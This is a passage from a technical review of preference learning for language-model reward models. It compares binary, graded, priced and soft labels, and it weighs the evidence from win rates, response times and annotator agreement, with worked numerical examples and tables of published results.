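If D is worth three typos, it should take priority in both columns. Weights and CDPO give it priority because their initial pushes are proportional to each improvement's value. Offsets don't, because the push on a single pair can never exceed 1, however large its offset. Two typo pairs together start with a push of 1.46, compared with 0.95 for D, so an offset loss prioritizes the typos over the medical advice. The filter always prioritizes D, even if hundreds of small improvements would be worth more.

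Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer can find the best available model by fitting a reward model to w and then maximising the average reward, given enough data to cover every prompt and pair of responses. CDPO reaches the same result only under the assumptions behind DPO, which let the language model fit every target and so make the right trade-off between reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When limited capacity forces a trade-off, as in the table, minimising squared error moves the model in the right direction, but only as far as a compromise.

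### Choosing the scale

With weights of 1 and 3, four typos outweigh the dangerous medical advice. Few developers would accept that, and no choice of loss can correct for the wrong weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes alternative weights of 10, 3 and 1 for nearly the same three grades. With those, it takes eleven typos to outweigh the advice. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical error matters 500 times as much as a lapse of style.

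Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers set weights, offsets and grade-based soft labels by hand, without any model of how people choose a grade. In their method, each grade corresponds to a range of reward margins, and training learns the boundaries between the ranges together with the rewards. The probability of a grade is

σ(upper boundary − m) − σ(lower boundary − m)

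For example, if "better" covers margins from 1 to 3, a pair with a margin of 2 gets that grade 46% of the time. If there is only one grade on each side of a tie and the boundaries are symmetric, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

Learned boundaries describe raters better than fixed numbers do, but they don't measure how much an improvement matters. The method measures margins against the random variation in people's ratings, so it places two grades far apart if raters seldom confuse them, regardless of how much the difference matters. The highest grade also has no upper boundary. If annotators always rate a good answer "much better" than either a useless answer or a dangerous one, their grades don't distinguish the useless answer from the dangerous one.

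Whitfill and Slocum propose using money to measure how much better one response is than another. They showed each labeller two responses, asked which was better, and then asked for the most the labeller would happily pay to get that one instead of the other. Economists have long used such questions to measure how much people value things that have no market price.

Money is a useful unit because its ratios are meaningful. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a score of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a score of 1. Labellers already understand prices, and prices make improvements on unrelated prompts comparable. One labeller may still quote higher prices than another for everything, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's answers by their standard deviation.

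They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, using prompts and responses from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and from Anthropic's preference data. Some labellers instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers said that adding a number took 6–10% longer than only choosing a winner. One high value, 6.34, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer to a question about data structures. A low value, 0.13, was for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family", where both responses were accurate.

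The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments gave broadly similar answers, but that leaves open how reliable the numbers are for chatbot responses. Their theory also assumes that value rises in direct proportion to money, which is reasonable for a typo but doubtful for a serious injury, because nobody can offer more than they have. Dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation further assumes that every labeller saw a similar mix of trivial and serious errors. A labeller who saw more dangerous answers would have all their prices scaled down.

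A more basic difficulty is that the impossibility theorem concerns the developer's priorities, while the price comes from a labeller who will never act on the medical advice. A labeller might pay little to spare a stranger harm, and a user might pay a great deal for instructions that endanger other people. A developer can learn from prices how much labellers value an improvement, but still has to decide how much weight to give people who were never asked.

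## Whether win rates reveal how much better a response is

Defenders of hard labels can reply that nobody needs to ask judges for prices. Judges make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones, so how often a response wins should indicate how much better it is. If so, ordinary comparisons already contain cardinal data, and the impossibility theorems for error-free labels would not apply because the errors carry the missing information.

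### When the inference works

To infer how much better a response is from its win rate, the developer must know the function that turns a gap in value into a choice probability. This function must be the same for every prompt, and it must keep rising, so that a larger gap always produces a higher win rate. The developer can then calculate the gap from the win rate. With the logistic function, a 60% win rate implies a gap of 0.41 and a 90% win rate implies a gap of 2.2, which is about five times as large.

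Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that comparisons can replace rewards under these conditions. When a reinforcement learning algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour and earlier comparisons leave it too uncertain, people repeatedly compare that behaviour with a fixed reference. The procedure averages their verdicts and inverts the function to get a reward. The algorithm needs no more trial and error than with true rewards, and the number of comparisons depends mainly on how complicated the reward function is.

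That procedure compares the same pair many times, but Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually have one comparison per pair. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that one comparison per pair can be enough if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as those a pre-trained language model computes, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary fitting then recovers the weights from many different pairs, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

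The guarantee applies only to the kinds of differences that appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues give cases in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward does much worse than the best policy, however many labels there are. To fix this, they lower the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly.

### When the function is wrong

Wang and colleagues also consider a developer who doesn't know the function. In their example, people compare three outcomes, and two different functions explain the win rates equally well. One is logistic. The other adds the gap to 0.5 until the gap reaches 0.3, then rises about half as steeply.

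| | First against second | Second against third | First against third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70% | 80% | 90.3% |
| Gap, logistic function | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| Gap, other function | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the developer can replace the second outcome with a gamble that gives the first outcome 61% of the time and the third 39% of the time. The gamble is slightly worse on the logistic scale and slightly better on the other. (The paper swaps the two percentages, which would make the gamble worse on both scales.) The scales disagree only when the chance of the first outcome is between 60% and 62%, so the example proves that a mistake is possible but doesn't show that it would be serious.

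The mistake can be much larger if the function differs between prompts. Suppose that correcting a typo is worth 1 and correcting a drug dose is worth 3, but judges are six times as erratic about medicine as about spelling. If the better response in the spelling pair wins 88% of the time, the better response in the medical pair wins only 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would then give the typo correction twice the reward margin of the dose correction.

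Whitfill and Slocum's main objection concerns flaws that everyone notices. A response with an obvious spelling error and one with dangerous medical advice may both lose nearly every comparison. The problem is partly statistical, because win rates close to 100% barely change as the margin between two responses grows. The table shows how many judgements it takes to estimate a margin with a standard error of 0.5.

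| True margin | Win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 17 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 7 | 99.9% | about 4,400 |

More data would solve that problem, but it would not distinguish pair A from pair D, because judges would still split 9–1 on both.

### Differences or ratios

Zhao and colleagues add that win rates can fail to reveal intensity even if the Bradley-Terry model describes judges perfectly. The model gives each response a positive score, and a response wins in proportion to its share of the two scores. What matters is how the score relates to the response's value, u:

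exponential scores: P(first wins) = e^(u₁) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂))

linear scores: P(first wins) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)

The positive results use exponential scores, for which the win rate depends on the difference u₁ − u₂. With linear scores, it depends only on the ratio u₁ / u₂. Suppose the two responses in pair A are worth 0.009 and 0.001, and those in pair D are worth 0.9 and 0.1. With linear scores, the better response wins 90% of the time in both pairs, although the gap in D is 100 times as large.

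In general, with linear scores, multiplying every value on one prompt by 100 leaves all its win rates unchanged, so the win rates don't show how much is at stake on that prompt. With exponential scores, adding a constant to every value on a prompt changes no win rate, but this is harmless because every model receives that constant whichever response it gives.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with linear scores, the best available model can be better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. The reason is much the same as for error-free comparisons. Suppose the model with 100 strategies has 100 indistinguishable groups of prompts instead of ten, and a different strategy is vastly better than the rest in each. The model will use at least one of these strategies no more than 1% of the time. If nearly everything at stake is in the group that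 needs that strategy, always using it would be about 100 times as valuable. The win rates are the same whichever group has the high stakes, so they would not reveal this loss.

The corresponding bound for error-free comparisons grows only with the square root of the number of strategies. That bound holds even when the values on every prompt must add up to the same total, whereas the linear-score theorem lets some prompts matter far more than others. Because the assumptions differ, the slower growth does not show that noise makes matters worse.

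Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot show whether linear or exponential scores are right, because linear scores with values u predict exactly the same choices as exponential scores with values log u. Anthropic's finding that its reward model's win rates followed the logistic curve is therefore equally compatible with both. To infer the strength of a preference from win rates, a developer needs an assumption about value as well as a good model of judges' errors.

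### Two tests against stated prices

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of values across the dataset. The prices their labellers gave had a distribution with a sharper peak and thinner tails.

This is weak evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model makes no such prediction. Its logistic curve describes how often judges err when two responses differ in reward by a given amount. How those differences vary from pair to pair depends on which pairs the developer collected. Adding thousands of near-ties to the dataset would sharpen the peak without changing how anyone judges.

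In their other, more relevant test, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the labellers' choices with DPO and another on the prices with CDPO. They then compared each model's reward margins with the prices on held-out pairs, and the CDPO model's mean squared error was 56% lower. They conclude that prices contain information about preference intensity that DPO does not recover from choices.

The test favours CDPO, which was trained on the same measure that the test uses. A difference in scale could also produce a large gap, since margins exactly proportional to the prices can still have a large squared error. Whitfill and Slocum partly addressed this by rescaling the prices before training to match the standard deviation from Bradley-Terry models. But they do not report adjusting the DPO margins to fit the prices before measuring the error.

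Even equal standard deviations would not make the test fair. Suppose that the margins and the prices both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. The DPO model's mean squared error is then 2(1 − ρ). CDPO is trained to minimise squared error, which favours predictions closer to zero when the price is hard to predict. With the same correlation, its error could be as low as 1 − ρ², which is lower by a fraction of (1 − ρ)/2. If the DPO margins were unrelated to the prices, a model that gave every pair a margin of zero would have half the DPO model's error.

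So caution alone could explain a reduction of up to 50%, and a modest mismatch in scale could explain the rest. If both models' margins had a correlation of 0.3 with the prices, DPO margins that varied 37% more than the prices would produce the full 56% reduction. The result is compatible with a real gain in information, but it doesn't establish one.

Comparing correlations would be fairer. *ResponseRank* proposes a suitable measure, the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true gaps, ignoring which response is better. It is 0 for a model that has learned nothing about how strong preferences are and 1 for a perfect one, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change it. Prices could stand in for the true gaps, which nobody can observe directly.

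### What response times add

A judge who hesitates may find two responses nearly equal. Timing each decision could therefore reveal intensity while the judge still only picks a winner. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological account, the drift-diffusion model. In it, a judge accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate equal to the reward difference r, and chooses when the total reaches a boundary on either side. With the boundaries at +1 and −1, and choices coded as +1 and −1, the model gives

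r = average choice / average decision time

Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference doubled. The times help most where win rates stop being informative:

| Reward difference | Win rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Raising the reward difference from 3 to 6 hardly changes the win rate but halves the response time. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method, which also uses response times, avoids this exponential growth. Their method also outperformed learning from choices alone in their experiments, including one based on about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the response times with the same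 drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the experiments provide little evidence about how real people behave.

Decision times can also help when judges' preferences differ. Suppose 80% of judges slightly prefer the first response, with a reward difference of 1.1, and 20% strongly prefer the second, with a difference of 8. The first response wins 60% of the time, as it would if every judge had a difference of 0.41 in its favour. Yet the average difference is 0.72 in favour of the second response. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and decision times together recover this average, even if each judge is anonymous and makes only one choice. The paper's estimator gives fast choices more weight, so the minority with the strong preference counts for more.

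The proof requires all judges to share the same boundary, which is the amount of evidence they need before choosing. Otherwise a hasty judge looks like one with strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later. It performed about as well as a version that was given the boundary in advance, while a method that used only choices had a bias that more data did not remove. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that models cannot always infer a new group's preferences from examples with only binary labels, but can when response times are added.

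The *ResponseRank* method sorts each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger margins. With simulated times, it needed only 61–83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry model. But speed was not a useful signal with the real times in MultiPref, where 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses. The researchers suggest this was because annotators also had to grade and justify their choices while being timed.

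Ranking the comparisons by agreement among MultiPref's four annotators per pair worked better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a collection of comparisons from other sources, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. This supports the view that choice probabilities contain useful information that a single hard label lacks. But the benchmark tests only whether a model picks the better response, so the gain doesn't show that agreement measures value.

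Response times may not distinguish pairs A and D either. If all judges share the same boundary and preferences, two pairs with the same win rate must have the same reward difference and average decision time. Real judges might take longer over the medical advice, because a wrong dose may take minutes to check and an obvious typo takes only a moment to spot. The method would then estimate a smaller reward difference for the medical advice.

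### How to settle the question

An experiment could measure choice probabilities and intensity separately on the same pairs. It would need a few hundred pairs from several fields, some with obvious but trivial flaws and others with subtle but serious ones. With 100 judges per pair, the standard error of the margin would be about 0.33 for a pair that judges split 9–1. A different group would judge intensity, so that one person's habits could not affect both measures. Comparing the answers from two halves of that group would show how reliable they were.

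The second group could state prices or choose between improvements in the responses to different prompts. Such choices compare the stakes directly, so they could also help distinguish exponential from linear scores.

Existing datasets fall short of this design. MultiPref has only four judgements per pair, and Whitfill and Slocum's training data has one labeller per pair, who supplied both the choice and the price. Developers could infer intensity from ordinary comparisons if one curve linked win rates to intensity in every field, but they would have to measure it separately if medical and spelling pairs with the same win rate consistently differed in intensity.

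## Whether stated strengths are signal or noise

A developer who can't infer the strength of a preference from win rates can ask judges for it, by letting them choose between "slightly better" and "much better". A grade that depends on a judge's mood or taste for strong language, rather than on the two responses, adds noise to a choice that was already clear. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that in such cases a developer can rank items more accurately by discarding the grades.

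### How grades can make a ranking worse

In their model, each answer k has a sign for the direction of the preference and a level for its strength. With two levels, a judge can answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. The probability of answer k is proportional to

exp( φ(sign(k) · d) + ψ(|k|) )

Here d is the true gap between the two items, φ is an increasing function that turns the gap into a tendency to pick one side, and ψ sets how common each level is. The gap affects only which side the judge picks. The level is drawn separately, so by assumption it adds no information about the gap once the direction is known. Such a judge is as likely to say "much better" about a corrected typo as about corrected medical advice, and as likely to say it when choosing the worse response as when choosing the better one.

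Xu and colleagues study a counting algorithm, which adds up the answers and ranks the first item higher if the total is positive. With many judgements, its accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of a single answer, which is the square of its mean divided by its variance. Suppose judges split 6–4 on a pair, and 30% of answers on either side are strong (level 2) while 70% are weak (level 1). The average level is 1.3 and the average squared level is 1.9, so the ratios are:

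graded: (0.2 × 1.3)² / (1.9 − (0.2 × 1.3)²) = 0.037

binary: 0.2² / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.042

Grading raises the squared mean by 69% but the variance by 91%, so the graded count needs about 13% more judgements to match the binary count's accuracy. With 100 judgements, the graded count ranks the pair correctly about 97.3% of the time and the binary count about 97.9%.

The penalty grows with the number of levels, because a longer scale leaves more room for noise. If stronger grades are never more common than weaker ones, the penalty for a 6–4 pair is at most 13% with two levels, 27% with three and 142% with ten. Xu and colleagues prove that the binary count always does better once there are enough judgements, and that the same holds for ranking many items.

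The theorem concerns the counting algorithm, which counts one "much better" as exactly two "slightly betters". Under the same model, the probability of each level is the same whatever the gap, so a maximum-likelihood fit would ignore the levels and do exactly as well with graded data as with binary data. Discarding the grades therefore helps only a method that would otherwise misuse them, as the counting algorithm does.

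### What changes when strong answers follow the gap

Suppose instead that each judge forms an impression equal to the true gap plus a random error, and says "much better" when the impression passes a boundary. This is the ordered-category model that Afsharrad and colleagues use. Under this model, judges who pick the better response say "much better" more often than judges who pick the worse one. In the table, the split is still 6–4 and 30% of all answers are still "much better", and only who gives those answers changes.

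| Assumption | Strong answers among the six | Strong answers among the four | Ratio, graded | Ratio, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level unrelated to the gap | 30% | 30% | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| Ordered categories | 33% | 25% | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| A closer link | 40% | 15% | 0.082 | 0.042 |

With ordered categories, one graded judgement is as useful as about 1.2 binary ones, even for the crude counting algorithm. In the last row, it is as useful as almost two. Graded and binary data are equally useful when about 31% of the majority and 28% of the minority give strong answers, so a difference of three percentage points is enough to reverse the conclusion.

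*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption to Xu and colleagues and reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats a finer label as the average of the coarser labels that could replace it, so a grade of 0.75 means that a binary label would favour the first response three times in four. Replacing the grade with one such binary label can only add noise. Under this assumption, finer feedback always gives a better guarantee on how well a reward model generalises.

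Both results are correct, so which one applies depends on how real judges behave. Xu and colleagues motivate their model with three datasets: winning margins in a season of NBA basketball, differences between users' film ratings, and differences between GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. In all three, large differences are rarer than small ones, but this is also true of every row in the table. The data would support the model only if large differences were no more common when one side was much better, which is implausible for basketball.

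They also ran a test on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using only films with at least 200 ratings. They treated the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison. For each pair of films, they used 70% of the comparisons to predict which film the remaining users would prefer, either by adding up the rating differences or by counting only their signs. Counting signs was more accurate over 100 random splits, with a t-statistic of 18.6.

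The difference is consistent, but the test scores only which option is preferred in held-out comparisons, not by how much. Suppose six users prefer film A by one star and four prefer film B by three stars. Adding up the stars favours B by 12 to 6, while counting users favours A. New users from the same population will pick A 60% of the time, so counting scores better on the test even if every rating is accurate. B might still give more enjoyment overall, as the ratings indicate.

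### How reliable annotators' grades are

The best direct evidence would come from many graded and ungraded judgements of the same pairs, but existing datasets offer only weaker evidence. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raw grades scored 0.489. The score rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest grades for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread grades, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. The two higher figures are high partly because the procedure removes disagreement.

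Even the raw figure doesn't separate strength from direction. This version of kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. A "much better" and a "slightly better" for the same response are two points apart, and so are two "slightly better" grades for opposing responses. Both disagreements therefore receive the same penalty, although only the second is about which response won.

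The grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points on a five-point scale. The grades therefore probably reflect the size of the gap in quality, at least partly. But annotators scored both responses just before comparing them, so they may have based the grades on those scores. The correlation is better evidence that annotators were consistent with themselves than that another annotator would have agreed.

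Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured agreement between annotators in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's verdict on each pair and kept the cases in which the others agreed on which response was better. When the others' average stated strength was at most 1.5, that annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was higher, agreement was 100%, across 3,929 verdicts.

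The perfect score almost certainly comes from NVIDIA's filter, which removed any pair whose three closest grades were more than two points apart. If the other two annotators' grades average above 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or 3. A vote for the other response would be at least three points from that grade, so the filter would have removed the pair. The counts fit this explanation, since there were 7,165 verdicts on 2,467 pairs, or just under three each. A fair test would need the grades NVIDIA collected before filtering.

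Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want AI assistants to use remembered information, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%). Xu and colleagues' model predicts equal rates. The difference of 15 percentage points suggests that grades carry information, but its standard error is about 11 points, so chance could explain it. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" comparisons to test their models.

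Grades from different people are harder to combine. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' judgements of aesthetic quality, reports that the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another, and average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them. These scores were for single items, but judges who grade comparisons must also decide what counts as "much better", and that grade conveys little when an annotator gives extreme answers four times out of five.

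Comparing each grade with the same judge's other grades, as Whitfill and Slocum do with prices, can remove part of this variation. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a way to avoid the scale by asking only for a choice, as an ordinary comparison does. An evaluator sees two comparisons with the winners already marked and picks the one in which the winner is more clearly better.

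People may also misjudge how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* cites this difficulty, and the extra effort required of annotators, as reasons to infer strength from response times or agreement between annotators instead of asking for it.

### What a grade costs

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that naming prices took 6–10% longer, though this was their impression rather than a measurement. Clicking one of three grades should be quicker than naming a price. If we take 10% as an upper estimate for grading, a developer could buy at most 11,000 binary judgements for the cost of 10,000 graded ones.

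For the 6–4 pair, grades are worth paying for if they behave as ordered categories, because 10,000 graded judgements are then worth about 11,900 binary ones. If the level is unrelated to the gap, the developer pays up to 10% more per judgement and, with the counting algorithm, needs 13% more judgements, which raises the total cost by up to about 24%. Whether the grades are informative therefore matters more than the extra time they take. Having three to five annotators judge every pair, as NVIDIA did, costs far more than collecting grades.

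### Strength in reward-model training

Developers tested grades before most of this theory appeared. In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2 reward models with and without a margin, which requires a larger reward difference for a stronger preference. *Llama 2* reports that the margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy by about half a percentage point on average, and by more than a point on pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better". A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew.

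In October 2024, Wang and colleagues compared three losses by training reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs. The margin and weighted losses used the values 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models trained from scratch and for models first trained to predict helpfulness scores.

| Loss | From scratch | After training on helpfulness scores |
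|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| With weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin added almost nothing overall, although when training from scratch it raised accuracy on safety from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. The weights added about one point in both columns. If the grades were pure noise, weighting by them would amount to repeating random pairs, which should not help. But the one-point gain is only modest evidence that the grades carry signal, because RewardBench has just 2,985 tasks and sampling error alone is about half a point per score.

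Later results are similarly small. *IRPM* (2026), which studies reward models that reason in writing before scoring a response, reports a 1.1% gain from a margin that grows with preference strength. Training collapsed when the strength itself was used as the reward, because the model kept widening the gap between scores even when their order was already right.

Khorasani and colleagues tested fixed margins in DPO on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, again with values proportional to the grade. They used a reward model to compare the responses with those from ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The margin version won 50.6% of the time with a one-billion-parameter language model and 54.8% with an eight-billion-parameter model (95% interval for the latter, 51.4% to 58.2%). Each figure comes from one training run, so the interval does not cover variation between runs.

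In using any of these margins, developers assume that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". A weak result could therefore mean either that the grades contain little information or that developers assigned the wrong values to them.

### Treating grades as ordered categories

The method that Afsharrad and colleagues published in March 2026 learns the boundaries between grades instead of assuming equal steps. Learning them together with the rewards creates a problem familiar from DPO. If every pair already falls within the range for its grade, scaling up all rewards and boundaries by the same factor lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. The researchers prevent this with a penalty on the squared boundaries. In the version that worked best, the boundaries are also symmetric, so "much better" means the same whichever response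 it favours.

They trained reward models from three language models of seven or eight billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. Averaging their results over these six combinations gives:

| How the loss uses the grade | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, symmetric boundaries | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

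Learned boundaries did best on average, but results varied widely. On RewardBench they came first in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. With Llama and HelpSteer2 they beat weights by 8.6 points, but with Zephyr and HelpSteer2 they trailed soft labels by 3.9.

Every method in the table uses the grades, so the table shows which way of using them works best, not whether grades beat plain labels. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with the plain Bradley-Terry loss only in an analysis of errors, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The model made 282 errors on RewardBench with learned boundaries and 433 with the plain loss. When it preferred the wrong response, the average reward margin was also smaller, at 0.5 instead of 3.8, which they interpret as less confident mistakes. But the penalty on the boundaries may shrink the whole reward scale, so the two margins are not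 directly comparable. The reduction in errors is stronger evidence, though it comes from one model trained on one dataset.

Their model could also predict grades to some extent. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Always guessing "equal" would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole and within one step for about 55%. Part of the model's advantage over that baseline comes from predicting which response wins.

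One robustness test shifted grades by one step. Even with every label shifted, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Unlike fixed margins, learned boundaries can adjust for consistently high grading. The result also suggests that exact grades matter little on a benchmark that tests only which response is better.

### How accurate a rating has to be

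Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive conditions on rating error under which strength information improves DPO. Their data include a rating gap g for each pair, an estimate of how much better the winner is. One of their methods, RDPO, uses the loss

−log σ( m − (β/β₁) g )

This is the offset loss with adjustable trust in the ratings, where a smaller β₁ means more trust. It comes from adding the rating to the reward that training maximises, so the model has to learn from the labels only what the ratings don't explain.

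Whether the ratings help depends on two errors. The rating error is the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap, over pairs like those in the training data. DPO's estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, but grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee for RDPO depends on whichever error is smaller. If the ratings are more accurate than what DPO could learn from the labels, RDPO has a better guarantee than DPO. If they are less accurate, its guarantee is about the same as DPO's, provided that β₁ equals β times the ratio of the rating error to DPO's error. Developers don't know that ratio, so they have to find a good β₁ by experiment.

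More comparisons reduce DPO's error but don't correct a persistent error in the ratings, so imperfect ratings should help less as the dataset grows. This would fit Meta's experience with Llama 3, although Meta used margins in a separate reward model.

Their other main method, ML-RDPO, adds a penalty for missing the rating gap:

−log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

V is the variance of the rating errors. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss has a finite target margin. For a rating gap of 1, the target is 1.23 when V is 1 and 1.003 when V is 0.01. The researchers chose 0.01 after tuning, and at that setting the winner's label hardly affects the target. The guarantee improves on DPO's when V is small compared with a quantity that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, so even quite noisy ratings can help. But it requires the observed rating gap to be normally distributed around the true gap,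 with errors independent of the label. A shared bias towards long answers would violate this however small V is.

Viano and colleagues tested the methods with GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. They trained three models and compared the models' responses with GPT-4's on two sets of prompts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and ML-RDPO in two. When only half the pairs had ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO.

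They then swapped the two responses' ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs. Performance fell quickly with β₁ at 1/40 but barely changed with β₁ at 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result. Both kinds of corruption are unrelated to the content of the responses, so they tend to average out over many pairs. But human annotators may share a mistaken idea of what makes an answer much better, and repeating their judgements would not reveal it.

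## Whether graded labels produce better models

Graded labels are worth collecting if models trained on them write better responses. A clean test would train two models on the same pairs with the same loss, one on hard labels and one on graded labels, and tune beta separately for each. Most published comparisons change something besides the labels.

### Soft labels as targets and as weights

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* comes close to isolating the effect of graded labels. Its hard labels are rounded versions of its soft labels, so the winner of each pair is the same under both. The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2-XS on six datasets. One of them, Plasma Plan, has about 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. The larger PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and judged the trained models' responses against GPT-4's.

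The table shows how often the trained models won. In the "target" columns (conservative DPO and soft-label IPO), the soft label sets the margin that training converges to. In the "weight" columns (the geometric versions), it only changes how much each pair affects training.

| Dataset | DPO, hard | DPO, target | DPO, weight | IPO, hard | IPO, target | IPO, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% | 31.5% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
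| Plasma Plan, no labels of 0.8 or more | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 18.2% | 21.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The researchers also compared the models with PaLM 2-L itself, which makes 12 comparisons for each loss. Soft targets did worse than hard labels in 11 of the 12 with DPO and in 8 of the 12 with IPO. Soft weights did better than hard labels in all 24 comparisons across the two losses. For DPO on Plasma Plan, the ordering was the same with two Gemma models, of two and seven billion parameters: soft weights did best, then hard labels, then soft targets.

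So the soft labels helped when they determined which pairs counted most in training. Weighting pairs this way is a gradual form of deleting close pairs, which many developers already do with hard labels. The experiments didn't test ordinary DPO with the close pairs removed, so they don't show that soft weights beat a simple filter. The gains were also smaller on the original response pairs from the Anthropic and Reddit datasets, where most labels were either close to 0.5 or above 0.95. On these pairs, geometric DPO led DPO by at most 1.8 points against PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, and by at most 3.1 points against the datasets' own winning responses.

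### Why the best predictor wrote the worst plans

Conservative DPO wrote much worse plans than DPO but predicted preferences better. The researchers checked how often each model agreed with PaLM 2-L about which of two new plans was better. DPO's accuracy was 94% on pairs like those in its training data, but it fell to 62% when GPT-4 had written one of the plans and 66% when GPT-3.5 had. Conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy.

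They explain this as a mismatch between two goals. A model that fits preferences well reproduces the judge's probabilities across all responses, but users see only the response the model writes. In the 100-action simulation described earlier, conservative DPO fitted the preferences well, but its most probable action was in a low-reward region, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, would pick a poor action.

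Greedy decoding can magnify a small difference. Suppose the reference model writes a weak plan three times as often as a good one, and judges prefer the good plan 6–4. The ideal soft-label model writes the good plan 43% of the time at a beta of 0.5 and 51% of the time at a beta of 0.36. This change hardly matters if the model samples its responses, but a model that always writes its most probable plan would go from never writing the good plan to always writing it. Real models choose one token at a time, so the effect would be less abrupt.

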